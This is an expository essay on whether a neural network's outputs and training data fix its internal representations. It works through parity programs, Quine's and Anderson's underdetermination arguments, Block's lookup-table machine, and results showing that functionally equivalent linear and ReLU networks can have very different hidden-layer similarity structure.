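# Do behaviour and training inputs determine a learned model's internal representations?

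## What does the question ask, and what would count as an answer?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. It turns an input (such as an image, a sentence or a string of bits, coded as a list of numbers) into an output (such as a label, or a probability for each possible next word) through a sequence of steps called layers. Each layer uses its own weights to combine the numbers from the previous layer into a new list. A network with L layers is thus f = f_L ∘ … ∘ f_2 ∘ f_1, where ∘ means that each function applies to the result of the one on its right. Each position in a layer's list is a neuron, or unit, and the number there for a given input is the neuron's activity.

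Training usually begins with random weights, which a program then adjusts by repeating one cycle many times. It runs the network on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Engineers specify the cycle, the examples and the shape of the network, but not how the finished network should get its answers right. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of networks, that people specify how models learn, "but not what they learn".

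Without looking inside a trained network, or model, we can then observe only its training inputs and its behaviour. The training inputs are the data it learned from, which play the part that sensory evidence plays for an animal. Its behaviour is the outputs it gives to inputs. The question is whether these determine the model's internal representations.

The answer matters because testing a model's behaviour is easier than inspecting its internals. Behavioural testing only requires running the model and comparing its outputs with reference answers, as Barez and colleagues note, whereas inspection takes computing time and researchers' time, and needs a kind of access that outside testers often lack. If behaviour determined internal representations, a thorough enough behavioural test could replace inspection. If it does not, two models with the same score may have reached it in different ways,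 one of which may fail under conditions that the test left out.

### Representations and world models

"Representation" has a loose use and a strict one. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, adopts the loose use, in which a representation is whatever activity a layer produces. For N inputs and a layer of D neurons, this activity forms a table with N rows, one for each input, and D columns, one for each neuron.

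In *Use and usability*, a review of the concept of representation across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) separate four properties that an internal state may have. It may carry information about something, the information may bear on the system's goals, it may be in a format that later steps can exploit, and later steps may actually use it. A state can have some of these properties without the others. The signals that leave the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but they need much more processing before anything downstream can act on it. A state could also carry relevant, easily decoded information that no later step uses. Claims about how a network works need the strict sense of the term, which requires use, so "representation" will mean the pattern of activity for an input, considered as carrying information that later steps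 use.

A world model is internal structure that tracks whatever produced the data, and the term covers both state models and transition models. In a network whose input is a list of chess moves, a state model would be activity that matches where the pieces now stand, and a transition model would be structure that yields the position after each possible next move. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, similarly distinguishes understanding the present situation from predicting the next one. It warns that a video generator can produce strikingly realistic futures and still be unreliable as a simulator if it loses hidden state.

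In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) consider only state models and define them by what is inside a network. Roughly, a simple function must map the network's internal activity to a simplified state of the world, with extra conditions to exclude trivial cases. They do not accept perfect performance as a substitute. As they point out, one could easily write a program that predicts every next board in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, and it seems unhelpful to credit that program with a model of the game. Some other researchers define a world model by performance, and under that definition behaviour would settle whether a network has one.

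### Two programs for one task

We can look more closely at the lookup table using parity, a task small enough to examine in full. The task is to output "odd" if a string of bits contains an odd number of ones and "even" otherwise.

One program, the table, stores every non-empty string of up to ten bits with its answer. There are 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 such strings. To answer, the program looks up the string. Another program, the switch, has a single bit of memory, which starts at 0. It reads the string from left to right, flipping the bit at each 1 and leaving it unchanged at each 0. For 10110, the bit takes the values 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, and a final 1 means "odd".

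The two programs give the same answers on those 2,046 strings, although one stores 2,046 entries and the other stores one bit. Their answers differ on strings of length 11. The switch is right on all 2,048 of these. The table has no entry for any of them, and adding a rule to output "even" whenever an entry is missing would make it right on exactly half, no better than chance.

Someone could of course extend the table. With 2,097,150 entries it would match the switch up to length 20 and fail at 21. For any finite test set there is a table that passes it, and no finite table matches the switch on every string. So "these two behave alike" can mean two quite different things: that they agree on a finite test set, which is all that anyone ever observes, or that they agree on all possible inputs, in which case they are functionally equivalent. (With real networks there is usually a further weakening,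 since they agree only approximately.)

Agreement on all inputs rules out every table, but it does not single out the switch. A third program, the counter, adds up all the ones and then checks whether the total is even. It gives the same answer as the switch on every string, however long, yet after 10110 it stores a 3 where the switch stores a 1. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block made the general claim about minds and machines that two systems could be exactly alike in their actual and potential behaviour and still differ in the information processing behind it.

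Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, also have trouble with parity. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites numerous experiments in which they train on parity and then fail on strings longer than those in training. The failure persists even when no string contains more than 50 ones. This may be partly because a transformer receives the whole string at once. According to *Continuous Thought Machines* (2025), a network that takes one element at a time could conceivably solve parity with the flipping switch, but the task is harder when all the elements arrive together. Failure on longer strings doesn't show that the transformer had stored a table, though, because many procedures are right on short strings and wrong on long ones.

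### Three questions

"Determine" runs together three questions that the parity programs help to pull apart.

The training inputs alone may not determine what a network learns. Suppose the data are the 2,046 strings with their answers. The table, the switch and the counter all fit them without error, so the data cannot determine which of the three the network learns. If training still produced the switch every time, the cause would be inductive bias, which is whatever, apart from the data, makes training favour one solution over others that fit equally well. It includes the network's architecture, its starting weights, the rule for adjusting them and any penalty on large weights.

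The question about behaviour is whether an observer who has an existing network's outputs, on some or all inputs, can infer its representations without knowing how it was trained. The switch and the counter show why this is separate from the question about training. Even if training on parity always produced a switch, someone who saw only the program's answers and did not know how it was made could not tell it from a counter.

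A complete description of a system's internals may still leave open what its states mean. Suppose the observer has the complete listing of the switch, and its bit is now 1. That could mean "an odd number of ones so far". If each 1 in the string records a press of the button on a lamp that was off at the start, it could also mean "the lamp is on". The listing is the same under both readings. Baker and colleagues give an example from the visual cortex, where certain cells respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. Such a cell carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, and a small piece of texture. If carrying information were enough for representation, the cell would represent all three. Facts about how the rest of the system uses the cell may narrow this down, but that needs its own argument and does not follow from the correlation.

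### The same up to what?

Before we can say whether two networks have the same representation, we have to decide which differences to ignore. Consider a switch that starts at 1 instead of 0, flips as before, and outputs "odd" when it ends at 0. The value in its memory is always the opposite of the original's, but it would be silly to call this a different way of computing parity.

Networks have far more freedom of this kind. The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so one can renumber them, rearrange the weights to match, and leave every output as it was. Rotations go further. They mix the neurons but preserve all distances and angles between the activity patterns for different inputs. Further still is any invertible matrix, that is, any linear recombination of the neurons that some other matrix can undo. Let r be the list of activities in a layer, and let the next layer begin by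 computing Wr, where W is its matrix of weights. Now replace r by Ar, for an invertible matrix A, and replace W by WA⁻¹. The next layer computes

WA⁻¹Ar = Wr,

exactly as before. Klabunde and colleagues report this as an argument for treating representations that differ only by an invertible matrix as equivalent.

Treating two representations as the same whenever an invertible change turns one into the other ignores the distances between activity patterns. Suppose a layer of two neurons gives (1, 0) for a first input, (0, 1) for a second and (1, 1) for a third. The third pattern lies at distance 1 from each of the others. Multiplying the first neuron's activity by ten, which is an invertible change, turns the patterns into (10, 0), (0, 1) and (10, 1). The third is now ten times as far from the second as from the first. Anyone who wants to know which inputs a network treats as alike needs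 the original distances, which a rotation would have preserved.

Klabunde and colleagues also describe a more technical problem, which they attribute to Kornblith and colleagues. When a layer has more neurons than there are test inputs, an invertible matrix can turn nearly any table of activities into nearly any other, so almost everything counts as the same. Even a rotation can change something that matters, because in some codings of words each axis has its own meaning, such as a scale from "bright" to "dark", and a rotation scrambles it.

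No class of changes is right for every purpose, but the wider the class, the easier it is to show that two representations are the same, and the less informative that result is. The switch and the counter differ whichever class we choose, because the totals 3 and 5 both correspond to a 1 in the switch, so no reversible change can recover the total from the bit.

### Evidence from inside, and what an answer has to state

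Researchers who look inside a network rely largely on two tools. A probe is a small predictor that they train to read a chosen variable, such as the parity so far, from the network's internal activity. An intervention is a deliberate change to that activity, made to see how it affects the output. In the switch, one could let the program process 110, overwrite its stored 0 with a 1, and then let it process 01. The answer changes from "odd" to "even", which is good evidence that the program uses that bit to compute its answer.

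*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an equivalent test on thirty small networks, each with six internal units, trained separately on the running parity of six-bit strings. Each network took in three bits and, in a separate run, three other bits. The researchers copied the activity of some units from the second run into the first, then fed in the same final bits used for both runs. The swap succeeded if the output was the correct parity for the second run's string. All thirty networks were 100% accurate on the original task, but the smallest set of units whose swap succeeded more than 90% of the time had two members in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. This difference is real but modest. The count can shift with the 90% threshold, and a network that spreads parity over three units might still compute it by the same mechanism as a network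 that needs two.

An answer to any of the three questions therefore has to state what the evidence is, what is assumed about the network or its training, and which differences are ignored. Theorists call a representation identifiable when, on those terms, only one candidate remains. Proving that a representation is identifiable means proving that no two networks match on the evidence but differ in a way that isn't ignored, so a single such pair is enough to disprove it. Experiments on separately trained networks estimate how often training produces such pairs in practice.

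A negative answer can also mean either underdetermination or indeterminacy. In underdetermination, the evidence fits several incompatible accounts, but one may still be true and further evidence may identify it. In one constructed example, a looping network of four noisy parity units and a simple one-way chain produce outputs with exactly the same probabilities two steps after the input. No number of trials of that kind can separate them, but recording one interior unit gives odds of about 20 to 1 after some 17 trials. Indeterminacy is the stronger claim that no fact of any kind makes one of the rival accounts the true one, as W. V. Quine held about translation between languages. The switch and the counter are a case of underdetermination, because inspecting the memory shows which is running. Whether the switch's bit means "odd" or "lamp on" is a better candidate for indeterminacy, at least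 if we consider only facts about the program.

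## Why have philosophers and psychologists doubted that behaviour reveals representation?

W. V. Quine argued for two theses that are easy to confuse, partly because he used one to support the other. His underdetermination thesis is that all possible observations would fit more than one theory of the world. His indeterminacy thesis concerns translation, and it holds that everything speakers are disposed to say would fit more than one translation of their language and that no further fact makes one of those translations right. In the 1970s, psychologists who studied mental images ran into a similar problem, and one of them, John R. Anderson, tried to turn it into a proof.

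### Rival theories for the same evidence

The eye receives a flat image that indefinitely many arrangements of solid objects could have produced. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn explains in *Rules and Representations* (1988) that the visual system usually settles on one arrangement because it behaves as though it assumed, for instance, that light usually comes from above. A viewer who is still in doubt can walk around the object and look again. Quine's thesis, by contrast, is about the case where all possible observations have already been made.

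Quine's argument starts with how hypotheses are tested. A hypothesis about electrons, for example, predicts nothing observable without other assumptions, such as assumptions about the instruments. When a prediction fails, scientists can therefore keep the hypothesis and give up one of the other assumptions. Quine concluded that evidence bears on hypotheses only in large groups, a view that philosophers call holism. If there is always more than one way to revise a group after a failed prediction, it seems that more than one finished theory should fit all the observations. This last step isn't a proof, because a later observation might fit one revision and not another.

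In *On Empirically Equivalent Systems of the World* (1975), Quine borrowed from the mathematician Henri Poincaré an example of two theories that fit all the same observations. In one theory, space is infinite and solid bodies keep their size as they move. In the other, space is the inside of a finite sphere, and everything, including measuring rods, shrinks as it moves away from the centre. An inhabitant could not find out by measurement which theory is true. Quine also considered a simpler pair, standard physics and a copy of it with the words "electron" and "molecule" swapped. The two contradict each other as written, but he counted them as one theory because swapping the words back removes the difference. Genuine rivals must still conflict under every reinterpretation of that kind. He ended with the fairly modest claim that our own theory of the world must have such rivals, whether or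 not anyone ever finds them.

### Rival translations for the same speech

For the second thesis, Quine imagined a linguist who meets a speaker of a wholly unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit", and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions and noting whether the speaker assents or dissents. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, such tests can show that the two sentences have the same stimulus meaning, which means that the same patterns of sensory stimulation prompt assent to both, but they can't show that "gavagai" refers to rabbits. A second linguist might translate the sentence as "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part". Since a part of a rabbit is present whenever a rabbit is, every test that supports the first translation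 also supports this one.

A linguist can't settle whether "gavagai" means "rabbit" or "rabbit-part" by pointing at the ear and then at the foot and asking whether this is the same gavagai as that, because the native word for "same" also has to be translated. If the speaker says yes, a second linguist can translate that word as "belongs with" and still take "gavagai" to mean "rabbit-part".

This case concerns what single words refer to, and the rival translations agree on when the whole sentence is true. For whole sentences, Quine used a different argument, based on his thesis that incompatible theories can fit every observation. A linguist who has translated all the foreign sentences about observable events must still translate a foreign physicist's sentences about unobservable ones. If two incompatible theories do fit every observation, the linguist can read either into the physicist's words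 without contradicting anything the physicist would say about what is observable.

Quine needed two more premises to conclude that there is no fact about what the speaker means. One is physicalism, in the sense that a question has a true answer only if the physical facts settle it. The other is behaviourism about language, the view that the only physical facts that bear on meaning are speakers' dispositions to observable speech. Given both premises, if rival translations fit all those dispositions, nothing makes one of them right. Without behaviourism, it follows only that the dispositions don't reveal which translation is right, and something else in the speaker's head still might.

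Quine's reason for the behaviourist premise was that everyone learns language from other people's speech in observable circumstances. That seems a weak reason for so strong a premise, because it describes the evidence a learner starts from, and the state the learner ends up in could contain much more. The linguist Noam Chomsky made the related point, which Pylyshyn endorses, that a well-defined claim about someone's internal rules is not indeterminate merely because nobody yet knows how to test it.

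Bostrom (1995), in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, splits Quine's indeterminacy thesis into two claims: that Quine has described all the relevant evidence, and that divergent translations fit that evidence. He objects that Quine never says exactly what counts as evidence. For example, Quine goes beyond assent and dissent when he lets the linguist favour translations that give the speaker psychologically plausible beliefs and a language simple enough to learn. Bostrom thinks that indeterminacy comes in degrees and that the actual degree is probably not very high.

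### Anderson's mimicry argument

People can picture a letter and rotate it in their minds. Psychologists in the 1970s disagreed about what kind of internal code they use to do this. Imagery theorists held that the code is spatial, like a picture. Propositional theorists, including Anderson, held that it consists of abstract statements, which are built by fixed rules and can be true or false, and that the same code is used for verbal information. In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, Anderson (1978) argued that behavioural experiments could never decide between the two views, because an experiment can only test a format of representation together with the processes that operate on it.

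His proof describes any such theory, M, with three functions. E encodes a stimulus S as an internal state, T transforms one internal state into another, and D decodes an internal state into a response. An observer sees only the stimuli, the responses and their timing.

Now take a different format, with its own encoding E\*. Suppose that a function f translates every state of M into the new format, so that E\*(S) = f(E(S)) for every stimulus, and that f⁻¹ translates back. Anderson builds the rival theory M\* by giving it these processes:

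T\* = f ∘ T ∘ f⁻¹

D\* = D ∘ f⁻¹

In words, T\* translates a state back into the old format, applies the old transformation, and translates the result into the new format. If M encodes a stimulus, transforms it once and decodes the result, the response of M\* to the same stimulus is

D\*(T\*(E\*(S))) = D(f⁻¹(f(T(f⁻¹(f(E(S))))))) = D(T(E(S))),

because each f⁻¹ cancels the f next to it. The same happens with any number of transformations. The two theories therefore predict the same response to every possible stimulus, and not merely to those in some experiment. M\* also passes through one state for each state of M, so if matching steps take equal times, the two theories predict the same reaction times.

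The proof requires f to be one-to-one, so that distinct states of M stay distinct, and f⁻¹ to be computable, so that a machine could carry out the processes of M\*. Anderson calls these requirements, together with the matching of the encodings, the preservation of internal distinctions. He thinks this condition is easy to satisfy, because it is roughly enough that a program could compute each encoding within a number of steps that we can bound in advance. A format fails the condition if it discards information that M uses. For example, a code that recorded only the lengths of a letter's strokes would be the same for an R and its mirror image, so no later process could recover which one the person saw.

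Anderson's example is an experiment by Cooper and Shepard, who showed people a tilted letter and asked whether it was normal or mirror-reversed. In the picture theory, the internal state is a grid of ones and zeros. The grid rotates by a small angle at each time step until the letter is upright, and a comparison with a stored upright letter then gives the answer. In the propositional theory, the state is a list of statements about the letter. For an R, the list contains its six strokes, the length and end points of each stroke, the angles between strokes, and the direction of each main point from the middle of the stem, such as 90 degrees for the top of the stem and 315 for the foot of the leg.

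At each step, T\* can just add a small amount to each direction in the list. Taken literally, its formula would redraw the list as a grid, turn the grid slightly and describe it again, but this changes only the directions. With steps of 10 degrees, a letter tilted by 60 degrees takes six steps in either theory, and both predict slower answers for larger tilts. Anderson judged the propositional version more plausible, though he called that a subjective estimate.

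### Are the mimics good theories?

Frederick Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions. Among the fallacies he listed was the assumption that an invertible function relates the states of rival theories. The objection is reasonable, because two real theories of memory may well differ in what they retain. But rejecting the assumption isn't enough to let behaviour decide between theories. The switch and the counter for parity give the same answers even though no such function relates their states, so Anderson's condition is sufficient for mimicry but not necessary. Hayes-Roth also held that differences of representation can change performance in kind, and that image-like models seem to differ from others in this way. Anderson's 1978 argument already answers this point, because it attributes the difference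 in performance to a format and its processes together.

Pylyshyn also attacked the argument, although he was on the propositional side of the imagery debate. In his later restatement, two theories are weakly equivalent if they produce the same outputs from the same inputs, but psychologists want strong equivalence, which also requires the same intermediate steps. Suppose two theories predict the same reaction times, but one calculates them with an equation, while in the other they follow from the number of operations performed. Pylyshyn says psychologists would generally prefer the second. He thinks evidence can even distinguish between sets of internal rules that produce the same sentences. If one theory attributes 40 rules to a speaker and another attributes 30 different ones, seeing individual rules appear or disappear could show which set the speaker has.

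This objection is a good one against a mimic with arbitrary delays, but it applies only partly to the letter example. Anderson points out that changing a number slowly is no more arbitrary than rotating a picture slowly. He seems right, because although a program could add 60 degrees to the list of directions at once instead of 10 at a time, it could also turn a grid of ones and zeros in a single jump. Neither format explains the slowness. To explain it, one would have to specify which operations are basic for the mind in question, which is part of what Pylyshyn calls its functional architecture.

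When the mimic has to translate back and forth, it must perform three operations in the time the original takes for one. Anderson assumes that the mimic works faster, arguing that nobody knows enough about the brain to rule this out. The proof still holds, but its conclusion then depends on an ignorance about the brain that might not last.

Anderson concedes more on complexity. The formula guarantees only that some T\* exists, and a simpler one may work, as in the letter example. He accepts that if the long formula were ever the simplest available, this would count against the mimicking theory. He also discusses Cooper's experiments, which seemed to show that the complexity of the material slows the matching of verbal items but not of pictures. A theory with one code for both could mimic this result only by assuming that the mind has a fast method but does not use it on words, which Anderson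 calls "outrageously inefficient".

Anderson allowed that behaviour, combined with parsimony and efficiency, might show whether the mind uses one code or several, but he doubted that it could show what the codes are like. Even on the number of codes, parsimony supported one while efficiency supported three, for spatial, verbal and abstract information. The programming language INTERLISP similarly added arrays and strings to the lists of its parent language because lists alone were too slow for some work. Anderson replied to both critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979).

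The theorem depends on leaving the processes unrestricted. Anderson acknowledges that behavioural data might single out one theory if someone could justify limits on those processes, but he saw no compelling reason to accept any particular limits for human minds. Some limits are known for an artificial network, because engineers chose its layers and the operations each layer can perform.

### Block's lookup-table machine

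Anderson notes that nearly every theory has at least one mimic, a theory that predicts the same behaviour, in which the internal state is just a copy of the stimulus and the processes acting on it do all the computation. The machine in Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) is the extreme case, because its processes only retrieve stored responses.

Block argued against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. He imagined a typed conversation of limited length, say an hour. People can type only finitely many strings in that time, so programmers could in principle write a sensible reply to every possible opening message, then to every possible answer to each reply, and so on until the hour is up. A machine stores the resulting tree of conversations, and at each turn it finds the branch that matches the conversation so far and prints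 the reply stored there. The machine can reply sensibly to anything for as long as the test lasts, but Block argued that it has no intelligence, because the programmers did all the thinking behind its replies.

Block's machine only needs to be conceivable, because he was using it as a counterexample to a claim about what intelligence is. He anticipated the objection that nobody could build it. If the person typing can choose among a million messages at each turn, which is surely too few, 14 turns already give 10⁸⁴ branches, and the observable universe is usually estimated to contain about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

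That answer works for his purpose, but it doesn't carry over to inferences about actual systems. If a program gives the right parity for every string of up to 20 bits and has only a thousand bits of memory, it can't be storing an entry for each string. Limited memory is therefore a good reason to deny that a real system is a complete table of its own behaviour. But memory capacity is a fact about the system's internals, and it rules out only the table, since both the switch and the counter would fit into a thousand bits.

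Block's machine could also pass a test of reaction times if its programmers stored a suitable delay with each reply. It would then be a pure example of the kind of theory that Pylyshyn thinks psychologists would reject, because it would match human reaction times without performing any operations that explain them.

### If someone can look inside

Anderson concluded that behaviour could not settle the format of a mental image, "barring decisive physiological data". He had little patience with the worry that observations of the brain might be as doubtful as people's reports of their own images. He thought it would be unreasonable to explain away a grid on the brain's surface that matched a picture of the imagined object, if scientists found one. But he found the physiological evidence of the time nothing like that. Researchers had found that the right half of the brain was better at spatial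 tasks and the left half at verbal ones. Anderson answered that the brain might still store all its information as propositions, with different propositions or different processes on each side.

Brain imaging later provided somewhat better evidence. Kosslyn (1994) describes an experiment in which people did the same task with large and with small imagined objects, and different places in the brain were active. One would expect this if images are laid out across an area of the brain that maps the visual field. It is better evidence than a difference between the two halves of the brain, since only the size of the imagined object changed, but the location of activity does not by itself show that later steps use the layout. More generally, *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that because rival programs can produce the same behaviour, any evidence for one over another has to bear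 on the states between input and output. It argues that the usual psychological evidence cannot do this unless those states correlate with types of brain state.

In an artificial network, researchers can record every one of those states. An observer who could do the same for M and M\* would find a grid in one and a list of statements in the other, so the mimicry argument gives no reason to expect that the two would remain indistinguishable. Anderson, however, shares the feeling that the distinction between two theories becomes almost meaningless when they match step for step. If any computable one-to-one translation is a harmless change, then M and M\* have the same representation, just as physics with the words "electron" and "molecule" swapped is still the same theory, and there is no difference that behaviour fails to reveal. If the difference between a grid and a list does matter, internal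 evidence can reveal it. Block's machine is an easier case, since anyone who opened it would find stored conversations.

Quine's theses are harder to answer. The one about theories already covers all possible observations, including observations of the inside of a brain or a network, though these can still eliminate particular rival theories. His argument about translation does lose its behaviourist premise once facts about the speaker's brain count as relevant, but in a reply to Chomsky he maintained that translation would stay indeterminate even given the whole truth about nature. The rabbit example doesn't establish this, because it shows only that a speaker's assent and dissent fail to distinguish rabbits from rabbit-parts. Quine would need a further argument that facts about the brain also fail to distinguish them, and he tried to supply one in his later work on proxy functions, which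 systematically reassign what words refer to.

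## Can two networks compute the same function with different internal representations?

Many networks have counterparts that compute the same function with different internal representations. Anderson built his rival theory by inserting a translation and its inverse, which cancel. The same construction works in a neural network's weights, and the proof takes one line. Both networks can be written down and run, so there is no need to argue about whether the second is plausible. It is harder to say how different the two representations can be, and what one would need to know besides the function to determine them.

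### Changes that leave every output alone

A ReLU ("rectified linear unit") neuron multiplies each input by the matching incoming weight and adds the results to a constant called the bias, giving a total z. Its activity is max(0, z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. It passes this activity on through its outgoing weights.

The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) defines a symmetry, in the strictest sense, as a change to the weights that preserves the output for every possible input. Swapping neurons is one such change. ReLU networks also have a scaling symmetry, which multiplies a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number a and its outgoing weights by 1/a. Because max(0, az) = a·max(0, z), the neuron's activity becomes a times as large, and the outgoing weights cancel that factor.

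Swapping neurons leaves the similarity matrix unchanged, but scaling a neuron changes it. Let H be the matrix whose columns are the hidden layer's activity patterns for a set of inputs. The similarity matrix is HᵀH, and its entry for two inputs is the inner product of their patterns, found by multiplying each neuron's two activities and adding up the results. Swapping neurons only reorders the terms of that sum. A rotation R also leaves the matrix unchanged, since (RH)ᵀRH = HᵀH. If one neuron is scaled by a large enough factor a, that neuron almost entirely determines which inputs count as alike.

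### Every solution of a linear network

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the whole range of possibilities for a very simple network. It has two layers of weights and no ReLU, so its output is

ŷ = W₂W₁x,

where h = W₁x is the hidden activity and W₂ holds the readout weights. The product W₂W₁ is just another matrix, so the hidden layer adds nothing to what the network can compute. It does give the network a representation, though, and the algebra is easy enough to describe every solution exactly.

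Here the translation is an invertible matrix Q, and its inverse is Q⁻¹. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves every output the same but changes the hidden activity from H to QH. The similarity matrix HᵀH becomes HᵀQᵀQH, which can be very different unless Q is a rotation or reflection.

The two networks can also differ in a way that Q does not cover. The training inputs may vary along directions that don't matter to the task. One network can copy this variation into its hidden layer, as long as the readout ignores or cancels it. Another may drop it at the first step, and then no matrix can recover it from that network's hidden activity.

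Braun and colleagues distinguish four kinds of solution among all weights that reach the lowest possible squared error on the training data. In the table, X is the matrix of training inputs and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

| Kind of solution | Quantity it minimises, besides the training error | Do the training data fix the similarity matrix? |
|---|---|---|
| General | None | No |
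| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖², the size of the overall map | No |
| Minimum representation norm | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², hidden activity plus readout weights | Yes |
| Minimum weight norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖², all the weights | Yes |

The general solutions include the other three kinds. Every minimum-weight-norm solution is also a least-squares solution, but a minimum-representation-norm solution may not be, because its condition doesn't constrain how the network treats input directions that never occur in training. The two minimum-norm kinds are the same if the input variables are uncorrelated and have unit variance. Otherwise each kind has its own similarity matrix, and the hidden activity of two solutions of the same kind can differ only by a rotation or reflection.

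To show how loose the first two conditions are, Braun and colleagues used a task with 16 items, such as a pea, each coded as a random list of numbers. The network had to output 31 yes-or-no facts about the item's place in a hierarchy (alive, a plant, not a bird and so on). They found a solution in which the table of hidden activity, 16 neurons by 16 items, forms a picture of an elephant. Its similarity matrix reflects the elephant and is unrelated to the hierarchy. In the minimum-representation-norm solution, two items are more similar the closer they are in the hierarchy. The minimum-weight-norm solution mixes the hierarchy with chance similarities between the input codes.

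### Two networks that copy their input

The smallest useful example is the identity task on two inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the output should equal the input. One solution is W₁ = W₂ = I, the identity matrix. Its two hidden vectors are the inputs themselves, at right angles to each other. Another solution is

W₁ = [[1, 1], [0, 0.1]], W₂ = [[1, −10], [0, 10]],

with the rows of each matrix in inner brackets. Multiplying the two gives W₂W₁ = I, so this network agrees with the first on all possible inputs. But its hidden vectors are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), which are less than six degrees apart. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, is 1/√1.01, or about 0.995. Judging by the hidden layer, one would say that the first network keeps the two inputs apart and the second treats them as almost the same.

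The second network needs large readout weights because it has to magnify a small difference. In the first network, the squared hidden activities sum to 2 and the squared readout weights sum to 2, for a total of 4. In the second, the squared hidden activities sum to 1 + 1 + 0.01 = 2.01 and the squared readout weights sum to 1 + 100 + 100 = 201, for a total of about 203.

No solution with two hidden neurons has a total below 4. Any invertible 2 × 2 matrix W₁ combines rotations or reflections with stretching by factors s₁ and s₂ along two perpendicular directions, and W₂ must undo the stretching with factors 1/s₁ and 1/s₂. The total is therefore s₁² + 1/s₁² + s₂² + 1/s₂². A positive number plus its reciprocal is at least 2, and equals 2 only when the number is 1, so the total is 4 only when both factors are 1. W₁ is then a rotation or reflection, which keeps the two hidden vectors at right angles.

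Suppose the lower-left weight of W₁ is slightly wrong in each network, at 0.05 instead of 0. The input (1, 0) then produces the hidden vector (1, 0.05) in both. The first network outputs (1, 0.05), which is nearly right, but the second outputs (0.5, 0.5), so its output no longer shows which input it received.

The same thing happens with random noise. An error E₁ in the first layer reaches the output as W₂E₁x, so large readout weights amplify it, and an error E₂ in the readout arrives as E₂h, so large hidden activity amplifies it. If every weight receives independent noise of variance s², the expected squared error over the two inputs is

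2s²(‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖²) + 8s⁴.

The bracketed term is the total just calculated. The correct output values are 0 and 1. With noise of standard deviation 0.05, each output is typically off by about 0.07 in the first network and 0.5 in the second.

The two networks have the same representation if we count representations as the same up to a linear map, since W₁ is invertible. That standard is legitimate and is used in theorems about linear identifiability, but it leaves out the difference that makes one of these networks fragile.

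### Which demands fix the representation?

Braun and colleagues prove this result in general for their linear networks. When the weight noise in the two layers is suitably scaled, the expected error grows with ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², so only solutions with the minimum representation norm are maximally robust to that noise. The training data therefore determine the similarity matrix of any maximally robust network.

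Requiring robustness to input noise does not determine the hidden representations. It singles out the least-squares solutions, because a small overall map W₂W₁ amplifies input noise least, but those solutions still allow an elephant-shaped pattern in the hidden layer. Requiring low error on new data does not determine the representations either. Braun and colleagues derived the solutions that do best on a second data set while remaining perfect on the first, and found that these conditions restrict only the product W₂W₁.

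Noisy inputs and test examples are both inputs, so two functionally equivalent networks give the same outputs for them, and no score based on those outputs can distinguish the networks. Noise in the weights enters partway through the computation, where the networks differ, so it can affect their outputs differently. Robustness to weight noise is therefore evidence about a network's internals, even though it is measured from outputs. Someone who can only supply inputs and read outputs cannot measure it, because they cannot change the weights.

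These results also pose a problem for two common methods of comparing networks with each other or with a brain. Linear predictivity measures how well a linear regression predicts one system's activity from the other's. Representational similarity analysis correlates the two systems' similarity matrices. To test both methods, Braun and colleagues randomly varied the weights of small linear networks among solutions of one kind, keeping the outputs on the training data the same.

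Linear predictivity depended mainly on the kinds of solution being compared and only slightly on whether the two networks computed the same function. Among networks with the same function, it was lowest when the regression predicted a least-squares solution from a minimum-norm one, because the least-squares network contained irrelevant variation that the minimum-norm network lacked. The correlation between similarity matrices fluctuated unpredictably whenever either network was a least-squares solution. It was constant between minimum-norm solutions, but still imperfect if one minimised the representation norm and the other the weight norm.

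So neither a high nor a low score establishes whether two systems compute the same function. A change in a network's representations over time does not establish that its function has changed, either. Braun and colleagues fitted a linear decoder at the start of a walk, and it soon failed even though the network's function stayed the same. Neuroscientists have recorded similar drift in animals whose behaviour stayed stable, and Braun and colleagues' results suggest one way this could happen.

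### Elephants in a digit classifier

Braun and colleagues next trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons to classify the handwritten digits in the MNIST data set. They then adjusted its weights until the table of hidden activity for 1,024 training images looked like a picture of two elephants. The adjusted network still assigned the same digit as before to every image in the training set, as they had required.

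The two networks agree only in a weak sense, because the scores behind each classification could change, and so could the classification of an image outside the training set. In a separate test, Braun and colleagues used only changes that they describe as preserving the network's function exactly. The resulting similarity matrix also no longer reflected the task, though it did not depict an elephant.

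Their exact changes included scaling, adding a "nuisance" neuron with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of 0, and duplicating a neuron while halving the outgoing weights of both copies. They also changed incoming weights along directions that never occur in the training inputs. For instance, if a pixel is black (zero) in every training image, its weights have no effect during training. Changing those weights preserves the outputs only for inputs in which that pixel is black.

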